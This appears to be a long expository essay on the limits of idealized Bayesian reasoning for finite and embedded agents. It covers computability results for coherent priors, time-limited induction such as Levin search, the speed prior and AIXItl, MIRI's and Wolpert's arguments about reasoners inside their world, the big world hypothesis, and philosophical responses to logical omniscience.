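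The Gaifman condition causes the trouble even without the rule that all arithmetical truths have probability 1. Suppose only the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, must have probability 1. If every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, the axioms prove each instance by calculation. Any finite collection of instances then has probability 1, so the condition gives the general claim probability 1. If the claim is false, the axioms refute some instance, and the claim has probability 0. The reasoner must therefore have the right answer before doing any mathematics. The same argument extends to every sentence of arithmetic, one layer of "all" and "some" at a time.

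Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem and proposed requiring definability only for simple empirical sentences, whose probabilities determine all the others. But Mercier and colleagues point out that this leaves out the mathematics that made the language worth having.

They therefore drop the Gaifman condition and require only that provable sentences have probability 1 and that probabilities add up for sentences that are provably incompatible. Some priors of this kind are limit computable. One construction goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless those already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. A program can determine in the limit whether a refutation exists, just as it can determine in the limit whether another program halts. The resulting prior gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so it cannot learn from evidence. Averaging several such lists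 that start from different empirical claims gives a prior that responds to evidence in the normal way.

Mercier and colleagues do not think limit computability is accessible enough for a finite reasoner. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve.

Nor can anyone improve on limit computability. Suppose a program could compute coherent credences, meaning credences that obey the two weaker rules. Another program could then use them to decide every question of arithmetic:

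1. Take the first sentence on a list of all sentences. The credences in it and in its negation sum to 1, so at least one of them is above 0. Compute both to more and more digits until one is visibly positive, and write down that sentence or negation.
2. Take the next sentence and ask which of the two, added to what is already written down, has positive credence in combination with it. Again at least one does, and the program will find it.
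3. Continue through the list.

For every sentence, the finished set contains either it or its negation. The set is consistent because a contradictory combination would have credence 0, and it includes every theorem for the same reason. It would be a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out, because any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that contains enough arithmetic leaves some sentence undecided. Credences that a program could only approach from below would not help either. A lower bound on the credence in a sentence's negation gives an upper bound on the credence in the sentence, so approximating both from below would make the credences computable.

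This result goes further than Church and Turing's, which showed that no program can give credence 1 to the logical truths and only to them. For pure logic, a computable prior can still be coherent if it is dogmatic. For example, a program can check any sentence against a world with exactly one object, and give it credence 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false. This prior gives credence 0 to the axioms of arithmetic, which need infinitely many objects. If the axioms of Peano arithmetic must have credence 1, no computable prior is coherent, even a dogmatic one.

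### Conditioning on proofs

A computable reasoner could instead begin with incoherent credences and correct them by conditionalizing on each theorem as it is proved. Its prior would follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" but ignore those for "all" and "some", and it would give positive credence to every combination of sentences allowed by the rules it follows. A program can compute such a prior, but the credences need not converge as the reasoner conditionalizes on more theorems.

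Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence $A$, and that $B$ and $C$ are theorems the reasoner has not yet proved. The reasoner gives each of the three a credence of 1/2 and treats them as independent. Since $B$ is a theorem, so is "if $A$, then $B$", and suppose the reasoner proves this first. Conditionalizing removes the possibility that $A$ is true and $B$ false, which had a credence of 1/4, so the credence in $A$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The reasoner then proves "if not $A$, then $C$", which removes half of the remaining credence in not-$A$ and returns the credence in $A$ to 1/2. The credence in $A$ has changed twice, although neither theorem has any bearing on $A$.

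Proofs of $B$ and $C$ would undo the effect, but by then other implications may have arrived, and there are always more that would lower the credence in $A$. Suppose that at some stage every theorem had a credence above 3/4 given $A$. Every refutable sentence would then have a credence below 1/4, so a program could separate the theorems of arithmetic from the refutable sentences. A variant of Turing's argument about halting shows that no program can do this, so there is always some theorem $B$ whose credence given $A$ is at most 3/4. A proof of "if $A$, then $B$" will cut the odds on $A$ by at least a quarter. The same holds for not-$A$, so theorems proved in an unlucky order can push the credence in $A$ up and down forever. Logical induction avoids this by not conditionalizing on proofs.

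### Adding a time limit

Putnam's recipe also applies to predictors with a time limit. If a predictor takes at most $T$ steps for each prediction, the first $n$ symbols of its diagonal sequence take little more than $nT$ steps to produce. A predictor therefore cannot do well on every sequence that a program can print with slightly more time than the predictor uses. It may still do well on sequences that need much less time, and time-limited versions of Solomonoff induction are designed to do this. The simplest, which Neth describes, stops searching for short programs after a fixed time and uses the shortest one found.

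Leonid Levin proposed a more systematic way to share out time in 1973. Levin search is for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the available time. If some $\ell$-bit program finds and checks a solution in $t$ steps, the whole search takes at most about $2^{\ell}t$ steps. If a 20-bit program needs one second, for example, the search takes at most about 12 days. For a 100-bit program, the factor $2^{\ell}$ is about $10^{30}$. The search is still at most a fixed number of times slower than the best program, but that number is usually far too large for the guarantee to be useful. Levin search also cannot choose among predictions directly, because nobody can check a prediction in advance.

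Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 applies the same idea to prediction by penalizing programs for being slow as well as long. An $\ell$-bit program that takes $t$ steps to print a string contributes roughly $2^{-2\ell}/t$ to the string's probability, but it contributes $2^{-\ell}$ to the Solomonoff prior however long it takes. The speed prior is computable because very slow programs contribute so little that a calculation can ignore them with a known error. Each extra binary digit of accuracy roughly doubles the work. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2016 that no program can compute the prior in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length.

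Under the speed prior, excess loss no longer has a fixed limit. If an $\ell$-bit program prints the sequence, the total loss after $n$ symbols is at most about $2\ell + \log_2 t$ bits, where $t$ is the time the program has taken so far. For a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, the bound is about 240 bits after a million symbols, which is negligible per prediction. But for a program whose running time doubles with each symbol, $\log_2 t$ grows by one bit per symbol, and the bound is no better than the loss from guessing at random.

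Hutter designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that limits computation time to $t$ steps per action and program length to $l$ bits. It considers programs that output each action together with a number meant to estimate future reward. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that this number never exceeds the reward expected under AIXI's prior. Before each action, it runs every remaining program for $t$ steps and takes the action with the highest number. This takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per action. With programs of up to 100 bits and a million steps for each, a computer performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40 billion years to choose a single action.

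AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits, judged by the reward estimates that it can prove to be safe. It may pass over an excellent program that has no short proof of its worth and choose a worse one that has such a proof.

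## What it means to be smaller than the environment

Limits of computability and time apply to every mechanical reasoner, including one that studies its world from outside, as Alexei does with his video game. Emmy has further problems because she is part of her world. Demski and Garrabrant list four: she has no clearly defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Her size most directly threatens Bayesian reasoning because, they argue, it prevents her from storing even one valid hypothesis about how the world works.

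Whether that follows depends on what "smaller" means. It could mean any of these:

- Emmy has fewer possible states than the world.
- She cannot hold a complete description of the world.
- She cannot work out what a description implies by the time she needs the answer.

### Counting states

In a world of five bits, three of which make up the agent, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible world states but only $2^3 = 8$ agent states, so each agent state is compatible with four world states. The agent's three bits have to hold everything it knows. They have room for a copy of the two outside bits, but they can't be arranged differently for each of the 32 world states. If the agent used one of the outside bits as a notebook, it would in effect have 16 states, which is still fewer than 32. It would have as many states as the world only if no bits were left outside it.

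The argument assumes that all 32 states can occur. If the two outside bits always matched two of the agent's own bits, only eight world states would be possible, and the agent's state would determine which one was actual.

Breuer (1995) proved a general version in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*: no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. According to *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012), the core of the theorem is that an observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole system if the observer is in the same state in both. The theorem holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws involve chance. It also covers infinite observers, which the counting argument does not cover because they may have as many states as the world.

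This limit causes few problems for Bayesian reasoning. Credences are meant to handle states that a reasoner cannot tell apart, and most of the differences Emmy misses, such as the exact arrangement of atoms in a distant star, don't affect anything she wants to predict. She would have a more serious problem if she could not even represent the possibilities.

### Holding a description

MIRI argues that Emmy, an agent who is part of the world she reasons about, cannot model that world in every detail. Such a model would include an equally detailed model of Emmy, which would have to be as big as Emmy herself and so could not fit inside her head.

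Quines seem to be a counterexample. A quine is a program that prints its own complete text. The trick also works in English:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. The part in quotation marks serves both as the text to write and as the text to quote, so the instruction does not need to contain a full copy of itself. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can use its own text in this way. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene in essence constructed a self-reproducing program long before anyone had built a computer.

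Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, applies Kleene's theorem to whole universes. Suppose a universe develops in discrete steps by a computable rule and contains a computer that can run any program and add memory as needed. Wolpert proves that this computer can calculate the state of the entire universe, including itself, at any future time. He compares the worry that the computer would need more power than it has to an old argument that no machine could copy itself without being destroyed, which John von Neumann answered by designing one that could.

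However, the computer finishes the calculation only after the moment it was asked about, so the result is not a forecast. On Wolpert's definition, the computer stops with the answer in its memory and keeps it there. If it stopped before the moment in question, its memory at that moment would hold a full inventory of the universe, including that same memory and everything outside it. This is impossible, because no finite inventory can contain itself and something else as well.

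MIRI's argument thus rules out an inventory written out in full, but not a compact description. A large world can have very short laws. John Conway's Game of Life takes place on an infinite grid of cells. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. With a suitable starting pattern, this world can run any program. An agent built out of its cells could easily store the rule, and also the starting pattern if that was simple. It would then have a true hypothesis that fixed the entire history of its world. To apply the hypothesis to itself, it would also need to know where it was, but specifying one of $2^{1000}$ cells takes only 1,000 bits. MIRI concedes that an agent could know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very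 approximately.

Whether a true hypothesis fits inside Emmy depends on her world. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits. If her world's starting pattern were much larger than she is and had been chosen by coin flips, she would almost certainly have no room for a description of it. Realizability may well fail for her, but being part of the world is not enough to make it fail.

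### Deriving the consequences in time

A true hypothesis is of little use to someone who cannot tell what it predicts. MIRI points out that if Emmy has not worked out how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence, she does not know how much credit to give the hypothesis when the evidence arrives. Her uncertainty about what follows from her own beliefs is called logical uncertainty.

In the Game of Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step. Predicting a cell one step ahead can require the states of nine cells, the cell itself and its eight neighbours. Predicting it two steps ahead can require 25, and $k$ steps ahead $(2k+1)^2$, which is about four million for a thousand steps. An agent made of cells would also need many steps to simulate a single update, so its simulation would fall further behind the world the longer it ran.

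Some predictions have shortcuts. A glider, a pattern of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a single division is enough to predict that it will move 250,000 cells in a million steps if nothing is in its way. But no shortcut works for every pattern. Some patterns run programs, and a general method for predicting whether they ever reach a given state would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So how much Emmy can predict depends on which questions she asks as well as on her size.

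### Limits for reasoners of any size

However large and fast a reasoner inside the world is, there is one kind of question it cannot answer. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an inference device broadly enough to cover prediction, observation and memory. A device has a setup, $X$, such as the program and data loaded into a computer, and a yes-or-no conclusion, $Y$. Both are facts about the history of the universe. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

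Every device has a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer, such as whether its own conclusion will be no. Whether it concludes yes or no, the opposite answer is correct. Wolpert shows that the question can be put in purely physical terms. In a universe with deterministic laws under which different states never merge, each possible state at noon leads to a distinct state at midnight. One set of midnight states therefore contains exactly those that follow from the computer's display reading "yes" at noon. If the computer must say at noon whether the universe at midnight will be outside this set, its answer will be wrong, even if someone has put the right answer into its program.

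Two devices cannot infer each other if setting up one never restricts the setup of the other. If they could, someone could set the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, which is impossible.

These results do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. They rule out only a device that can answer everything. For any single quantity, there is some possible device that infers it, and most of what Emmy wants to know is not about her own answers. The results matter more when the world reacts to a prediction. In MIRI's example, a mapmaker tries to map the route of an unfinished road, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route.

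### The big world hypothesis

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment," as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The research institute Amii (2023), announcing an earlier talk by Javed, wrote that such an agent cannot represent the best policy or the optimal value function, which gives the future reward available from each situation.

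This is a claim about behaviour, and the length of the environment's description doesn't determine whether it is true. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can store a perfect move for every position. Conversely, a thermostat can do its job well without any model of the universe it is in.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis with a rival view, that neural networks, as they grow, come to represent reality in the same way. If so, an agent trained in a good enough simulation might need no further learning in the real world. The two views are partly compatible, because an agent could learn the right laws and still be far too small to derive what they imply.

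Javed and Sutton's hypothesis suggests that a small agent should keep adjusting its approximations to its current surroundings instead of settling on a fixed solution. Researchers have usually studied this by imposing a limit on the agent by hand, for instance on its memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a kind of environment that limits every agent inside it. The environment is universal, like the machine in Solomonoff induction, and local, meaning that every part follows the same rule and is affected only by a finite neighbourhood at each step. The Game of Life is an example. An agent is a finite region with cells for input, output and internal memory.

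Because the region is finite, the agent's capacity is finite too, and there are behaviours it cannot produce. With constant input, for example, a three-bit agent must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat itself. The counting argument therefore still applies in a world with no upper limit on its complexity. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that if outside influences reach the agent's memory only through its input cells, it is equivalent to an ordinary agent that receives observations and sends out actions. Under that condition, Emmy again has the equivalent of a screen and a controller, so the model captures her small size but not the blurred boundary that Demski and Garrabrant also emphasized.

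### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. With $K(x)$ again the length of the shortest program for $x$, let $K(x \mid y)$ be the length of the shortest that prints $x$ when given $y$. An agent's interactivity over some future period is

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}),$$

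where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that only prints 0s scores almost nothing, because its future is simple. One that prints coin flips also scores almost nothing, because its past does not help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. The claim that this measures a capacity for continual adaptation is, in their words, a "thesis", which they acknowledge to be speculative.

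The thesis is doubtful, because an agent can score highly without adapting to anything. An agent that plays the same random-looking million-bit recording over and over scores about a million bits, since the recording has no short description on its own but the past contains a copy.

One theorem places an agent's highest possible interactivity between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour, although the definition also counts inputs. A three-bit agent that kept receiving the million-bit recording from its environment would have high interactivity without contributing anything to it. The limit is more convincing for an agent that receives only its own outputs, which is the case that was tested.

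Because no program can compute $K$ in general, the experiment replaced it with prediction errors. A policy network produced a list of 1,000 numbers at each step, and its only input was the list it had produced before. A second, linear network learned to predict the policy's future outputs. At every step the researchers ran the policy ten steps ahead and measured the predictor's squared errors twice, once with the predictor frozen and once with it learning along the way. They then adjusted the policy to widen the gap:

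$$\text{interactivity} \approx \text{errors when frozen} - \text{errors when learning}.$$

The experiment compared two types of policy network. In a deep linear network, each layer only takes weighted sums of the layer before. A ReLU network also replaces negative values with zero between layers, which lets it represent far more functions. The ReLU policy's interactivity collapsed, and its outputs had no predictable structure. The linear policy sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a frozen predictor could follow for a short time and a learning one could follow indefinitely. Widening the linear network helped slightly, and deepening it, up to four layers, helped a great deal.

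Lewandowski and colleagues read this as evidence that interactivity grows with capacity. But a stack of linear layers can represent only what a single full-width linear layer can, so the benefit of depth must come from how the network changes during training. Looking ten steps ahead through four layers amounts to training a 40-layer network, and the researchers note that the resulting instability could partly explain why the ReLU networks failed.

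### Whether to stop learning

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude from their second theorem that an agent seeking interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it ever stops learning. They present the theorem as meeting the two criteria that *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, 2024) sets out for simulated environments that reflect the demands of continual learning.

The part about learning follows largely from the definitions. If the predictor in the experiment stops learning, the two error terms become identical and their difference is zero. In the version for general agents, an agent stops learning when its internal state never changes again, so it cannot remember its last input. The agent with the recording counts as still learning because it has to keep track of its place. Neither version shows that an agent with another goal, such as accurate prediction, should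 never stop learning.

Whether continued learning makes a predictor more accurate depends on its environment. Suppose a sequence alternates between long stretches of 90 per cent 1s and equally long stretches of 90 per cent 0s. A predictor that must use one fixed probability can do no better than 1/2, which gives an average log loss of 1 bit per symbol. One that adjusts to recent symbols has an average loss of little more than 0.47 bits once it has caught up with each change. But if the sequence is 90 per cent 1s throughout, a predictor that already gives 1 a probability of 0.9 gains nothing by learning more, however big the rest of the world is, and it will do worse if it keeps reacting to chance runs of 0s.

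Learning also takes up capacity that the agent could use for something else, and once its memory is full, anything new overwrites something old. A small agent often cannot tell whether its surroundings have permanently stopped changing, so it has reason to reserve some capacity for learning. How much to reserve depends on how often the surroundings change and how much harm results from noticing a change late.

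## Logical omniscience and how to drop it

A reasoner that knows the right laws but has no time to work out what they imply needs credences about logic and mathematics, such as how a long calculation will come out. The probability axioms rule out such credences because they require logical omniscience. Since the 1960s philosophers have tried to weaken the axioms enough to permit ignorance of logic without permitting every kind of muddled reasoning.

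### From the axioms to omniscience

In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring trace logical omniscience to two consequences of the probability axioms: every logical truth has credence 1, and no claim has higher credence than anything it entails. Both hold no matter how hard the proof is to find. A person may lack a credence in some claims, but the credences she does have must respect every logical relation among the claims they are about.

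Maya lives on an island. She is certain that the ferry is not running today, that no post reaches the island if the ferry is not running, and that her parcel will not come if no post reaches the island. She has not drawn the conclusion, and her credence that the parcel will come today is 0.5. The probability axioms require it to be 0, because the parcel does not come in any possibility consistent with her certainties. Most people would agree that she has made a mistake, because the proof has only two steps. But she violates the probability axioms in exactly the same way as someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and doubts a theorem whose only proof is a thousand pages long.

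Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the theory requires credence 1 in the correct digit and 0 in the other nine. To comply, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) starts from this example.

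Assuming logical omniscience also distorts advice about what to do. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) describes a case in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic puzzle within seconds, and the answer is on a note within Watson's reach. Looking at the note is obviously permissible. But standard decision theory represents Watson as already certain of the answer, so it counts the small effort of looking as a waste.

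### Possibilities a person has not ruled out

Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) restates his proposal as two rules. A person must be certain of a logical truth only when she knows that it is one, and her credence that one or the other of two claims is true must equal the sum of her credences in each only when she knows that they cannot both be true. Maya has not ruled out that the parcel will come, so she may keep her credence of 0.5.

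Dropping logical omniscience also changes the Dutch book argument. A customer can lose money to a bookmaker who knows more logic than she does, just as she can lose it to one who knows more about horses, and neither loss shows that she is irrational. On Hacking's view, she is irrational only if a bookmaker who knows no more than she does could guarantee her a loss.

The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this permits any incoherence the person is unaware of, however blatant. Hacking had deliberately set no general conditions on what a person must recognize. Even requiring people to accept whatever follows by modus ponens (the step from "$A$" and "if $A$, then $B$" to "$B$") would restore most of logical omniscience.

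Pettigrew develops the proposal more systematically. The Dutch book and accuracy arguments lead to omniscience only because they compare outcomes across the logically possible worlds. He argues that they should use the personally possible worlds, which are those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental process, because rationality means doing as well as one can from one's own limited perspective. A person can tell that an option is worse if it is worse in every world she leaves open, but she may have no way to tell if it is worse only in the logically possible ones.

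With this change, both arguments support a weaker norm, which he calls Personal Probabilism. It requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the truth values that sentences have in her personally possible worlds. Suppose she has credences in three sentences, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and has not noticed that $C$ means "$A$ or $B$". She leaves open all eight combinations of true and false, so any three credences are permissible, even a lower one in $C$ than in $A$. Once she notices what $C$ means, only four combinations remain. Her credence in $C$ must now be at least as high as her credence in either $A$ or $B$, and no higher than their sum. If she then discovers that $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, it must equal the sum. The norm becomes stricter as she learns more logic, and in the limit it coincides with the usual axioms.

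### Learning a piece of logic

A norm for credences at one moment does not settle how they should change when a person makes a logical discovery. The question matters for ordinary science. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, whose perihelion, the point nearest the sun, was advancing in a way that earlier theory had not explained. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians cannot count it as support. If Einstein's credence in the evidence $E$ was already 1, conditionalizing on $E$ leaves his credence in the theory $H$ where it was:

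$$Cr(H \mid E) = \frac{Cr(H \text{ and } E)}{Cr(E)} = Cr(H).$$

This is the problem of old evidence. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber argued that it arises from logical omniscience. Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his equations entailed the anomaly, not because of the anomaly itself. A logically omniscient physicist would have known of this entailment as soon as he wrote the equations down.

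Garber's solution treats "$H$ entails $E$" as one unanalysed sentence, with no internal structure that the axioms could act on. He thinks of Bayesian theory as a pocket calculator for particular problems, not as a design for a robot scientist, so the user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. To make the new sentence behave like an entailment, he adds a rule corresponding to modus ponens. Anyone certain of both "$H$" and "$H$ entails $E$" must be certain of $E$. He proves that under these rules nearly every sentence of this kind can have a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The physicist can then learn it by ordinary conditionalization. In Garber's numerical example, the physicist is certain of $E$ and divides the rest of his credence as follows:

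| | $H$ entails $E$ | $H$ does not entail $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| $H$ is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

His credence in $H$ is 0.4. When he discovers the entailment, the right-hand column drops out, and his credence rises to $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$.

The example shows that old evidence can support a theory, but not that it should. If the top row were 0.1 and 0.3, and the bottom row 0.3 and 0.3, the same discovery would lower the credence in $H$ from 0.4 to 0.25, and these numbers also satisfy all of Garber's rules. Garber expected the history of science to show the right pattern of credences in the famous cases. Glymour agreed that the discovery of a logical connection is what matters, but he thought the interesting question was which connections make evidence relevant, and that credences do little to answer it.

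Eells raised a different objection, that the calculator's user must still be certain of every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not". Even a short list of sentences can be combined into truths too complicated for anyone to recognize. Maya's case is a small example. Her credence of 0.5 breaks the axioms if the calculator has separate entries for the ferry, the post and the parcel and builds her premises from them, but it is allowed if each of her "if" sentences is entered as an unanalysed whole. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, so whether her credence breaks the axioms depends on how somebody chose to write the problem down.

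Pettigrew adds that some logical learning does not consist in learning a sentence in which the person already had a credence. The woman who notices that $C$ means "$A$ or $B$" may never have considered a sentence stating that fact. She simply stops regarding four of the eight combinations as possible. For such cases he proposes a rule called superconditionalization:

1. Find weights for the personally possible worlds that add up to the person's present credences.
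2. Delete the worlds that she has ruled out.
3. Scale up the remaining weights until they sum to 1, and read off the new credences.

Suppose she now understands $C$ and has credences of 1/4 in $A$, 2/3 in $B$ and 3/4 in "$A$ or $B$". The only weights that fit are 2/12 for both being true, 1/12 for $A$ alone, 6/12 for $B$ alone and 3/12 for neither. If she then learns from a truth table that $A$ and $B$ are not both true, she deletes the weight for both and divides the others by 10/12. Her new credences are 1/10 in $A$, 6/10 in $B$ and 7/10 in "$A$ or $B$". He proves that anyone who plans to respond in a way that fits no such weights is open to a Dutch book, and that some alternative is sure to be more accurate.

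The credences fix the weights in that example, but often they do not, and the rule then requires very little. If her credence in each of the three sentences is 0.5 before she notices what $C$ means, one set of weights that fits puts 1/2 on "$A$ true, $B$ and $C$ false" and 1/2 on "$A$ false, $B$ and $C$ true". When she learns that $C$ means "$A$ or $B$", the first combination is ruled out and she becomes certain that $A$ is false. If $A$ and $B$ are swapped in these weights, learning this makes her certain that $A$ is true. The rule permits either response, although finding out what $C$ means is no evidence about $A$.

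### Requiring only the obvious steps

A natural way to make these norms stricter is to require people to respect obvious entailments and excuse them for the rest. Skipper and Bjerring and Elga and Rayo both explain why this fails. Suppose that $A_1$ obviously entails $A_2$, which obviously entails $A_3$, and so on up to $A_n$. If credence may never fall across an obvious step, then

$$Cr(A_1) \le Cr(A_2) \le \cdots \le Cr(A_n).$$

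The person must therefore be at least as confident of the last sentence as of the first, even if the link between them is far from obvious. Any long proof can be a chain of obvious steps, so requiring a person to respect every such step amounts to requiring them to be logically omniscient.

The argument assumes that each step preserves credence exactly. A norm that let credence fall by up to 0.01 at each obvious step would place no constraint on the conclusion of a hundred-step proof. But it would also permit a small doubt about every obvious inference, including those people make with no risk of error.

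Skipper and Bjerring avoid the problem by describing what a person can infer instead of what she must already believe. They spread her credence over sets of sentences that may be incomplete or contradictory, and measure her resources by the number of inference steps, $n$, she can take. When she reasons, she adds to each set some sentences that follow from it within $n$ steps, and the set keeps its share of her credence. Every set to which Maya gives any credence contains her three premises. With one step she can add that no post will reach the island, and with two that the parcel will not come. In general, if $B$ follows from $A$ within $n$ steps, a person with credence $x$ in $A$ can reason her way to a credence of at least $x$ in $B$. This does not extend to chains of every length, because two inferences that each take at most $n$ steps may together take more.

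The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago replied that a theory of rationality should cover what people ought to infer as well as what they can. Skipper and Bjerring doubt that a formal theory should do this, since a person who drew every inference she could would fill her mind with trivialities. They are right that nobody should draw every inference, but Maya may need a particular one to avoid wasting an afternoon waiting for the parcel, and Skipper and Bjerring's framework doesn't distinguish it from the many useless ones. The framework also allows her to have any credences before she reasons, including more confidence that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

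Dogramaci bases the missing distinction on a person's interests. He starts with an example from David Christensen, who defends omniscience as an ideal. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. Christensen thinks her mistake is a failure to respect logic, and that someone with no such failures would be logically omniscient. Dogramaci replies that Kelly is at fault because she ought to care whether she is in danger. He adopts Gilbert Harman's principle that people should not clutter their minds with consequences that do not matter to them. On this view an ideally rational person breaks no norm of rationality, and "calculate faster" is not such a norm. Christensen also compares ideal belief to ideal chess, but a chess player has to move every turn, while a believer can often have no opinion.

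Dogramaci's proposed norms govern reasoning over time. For instance, if a person is considering a claim along with evidence that puts her in a position to know it, she must become certain of it on the basis of that evidence. If she is considering two claims and can know that the first is true only if the second is, but is less confident in the second, she must raise her credence in the second or lower her credence in the first. He thinks that rules for credences at a single moment follow from rules like these. The chain argument has less force here, because nobody is considering the middle lines of an undiscovered proof.

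Kelly is at fault on Dogramaci's account, because she needs only one simple step. Maya is harder to classify. Her conclusion takes two steps, and she may care about the post only because it bears on the parcel. Whether she is already in a position to know that the parcel will not come depends on an idea that he illustrates but does not define.

Elga and Rayo give up a different assumption, that a person has a single set of credences. Two people might both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, yet only one thinks of it when trying to complete a six-letter word ending in MT. The other would at once agree that "dreamt" ends in MT, so she can use the information for some tasks but not for this one. Elga and Rayo represent her by a table that pairs each kind of situation with its own set of credences. The credences in each row satisfy the probability axioms but may differ between rows. In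 any situation, she should choose the option with the highest expected value by the credences in the row for that situation.

To count as logically competent, a person must, in every situation, apply "and", "or" and "not" correctly to the sentences she is attending to. She may then respect each obvious step in some situation without respecting all of them in any one situation, so she need not reach the conclusion they jointly imply. Maya may think of the ferry when she plans a trip but not when she decides whether to wait in for the parcel. Once she considers all three premises when making that decision, a credence of 0.5 is no longer permissible.

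The model also covers thinking. Moriarty offers Watson, for £5, a ticket that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The first half of the sentence amounts to "it is sunny" and the second half to "it is windy and not sunny", but Watson cannot see this at a glance. As he considers each part in turn, he learns how its truth depends on the truth of smaller parts, and he conditionalizes on this in every row of his table. By the end his credence in the sentence is 0, and he declines the ticket. He can also assess the choice of what to think about next by its expected value, although Elga and Rayo acknowledge the threat of a regress, since assessing that choice takes thought too.

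Elga and Rayo's rule for competence is still too strict in places. In an example they credit to Dogramaci, a poker player has credences of 4/52 that the next card from a full deck will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart and 1/52 that it will be the ace of hearts. The rule requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be exactly 16/52, although she may reasonably not have done the sum. The table can also be too flexible. If its situations are narrow enough, it can fit any behaviour, so someone has to decide how finely to divide them. Elga and Rayo suggest balancing how well the table captures a person's rational dispositions against how systematic it is, which leaves room for judgement.

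### What a person may not doubt

If people may doubt any logical truth they have not proved, it is unclear what these norms forbid. Dogramaci raised this objection to a theory by Robbie Williams that resembles Hacking's but relies on what a person thinks might be true, not on what she knows. Under Williams's theory, a student who follows a proof and is certain of its premises but still doubts its conclusion breaks no rule, because he thinks the conclusion might be false. Any apparent violation could likewise be a sign that the person leaves open more possibilities than others assumed.

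Pettigrew answers that there is no claim everybody must be certain of, but each person may have claims that *she* must be certain of. He has derived the law "if $p$ implies $q$, then not-$q$ implies not-$p$" many times while teaching logic, so he has ruled out every world where it fails. If a mental slip left him with a credence of 0.5 in it, he would violate Personal Probabilism. This shows that the norm does forbid something, but only a mismatch between what people have worked out and how confident they are. It doesn't yet apply to Maya, because it applies to someone who has finished reasoning and she has not begun.

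He has a separate test for people like her, based on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. A person who will conditionalize on new information before making a decision never expects it to worsen her choice, and she expects it to improve her choice if it might change her mind. Logical information takes time and effort to obtain, so she ought to obtain it when the expected gain outweighs them. Suppose that correctly naming a remote digit of pi wins £10. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in each digit expects £1 from guessing and £10 if she computes the digit first. She should therefore compute it if she values the time and effort at less than £9, which is the answer Savage wanted. A similar theorem holds for accuracy, though applying it requires a view on how much effort a gain in accuracy is worth.

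Maya is probably at fault on this test, since a second's thought could save her an afternoon. The test also explains why a reasoner with unlimited reasoning power should know every logical truth but not every fact about the world, since it can prove things without effort but may still need effort to make observations.

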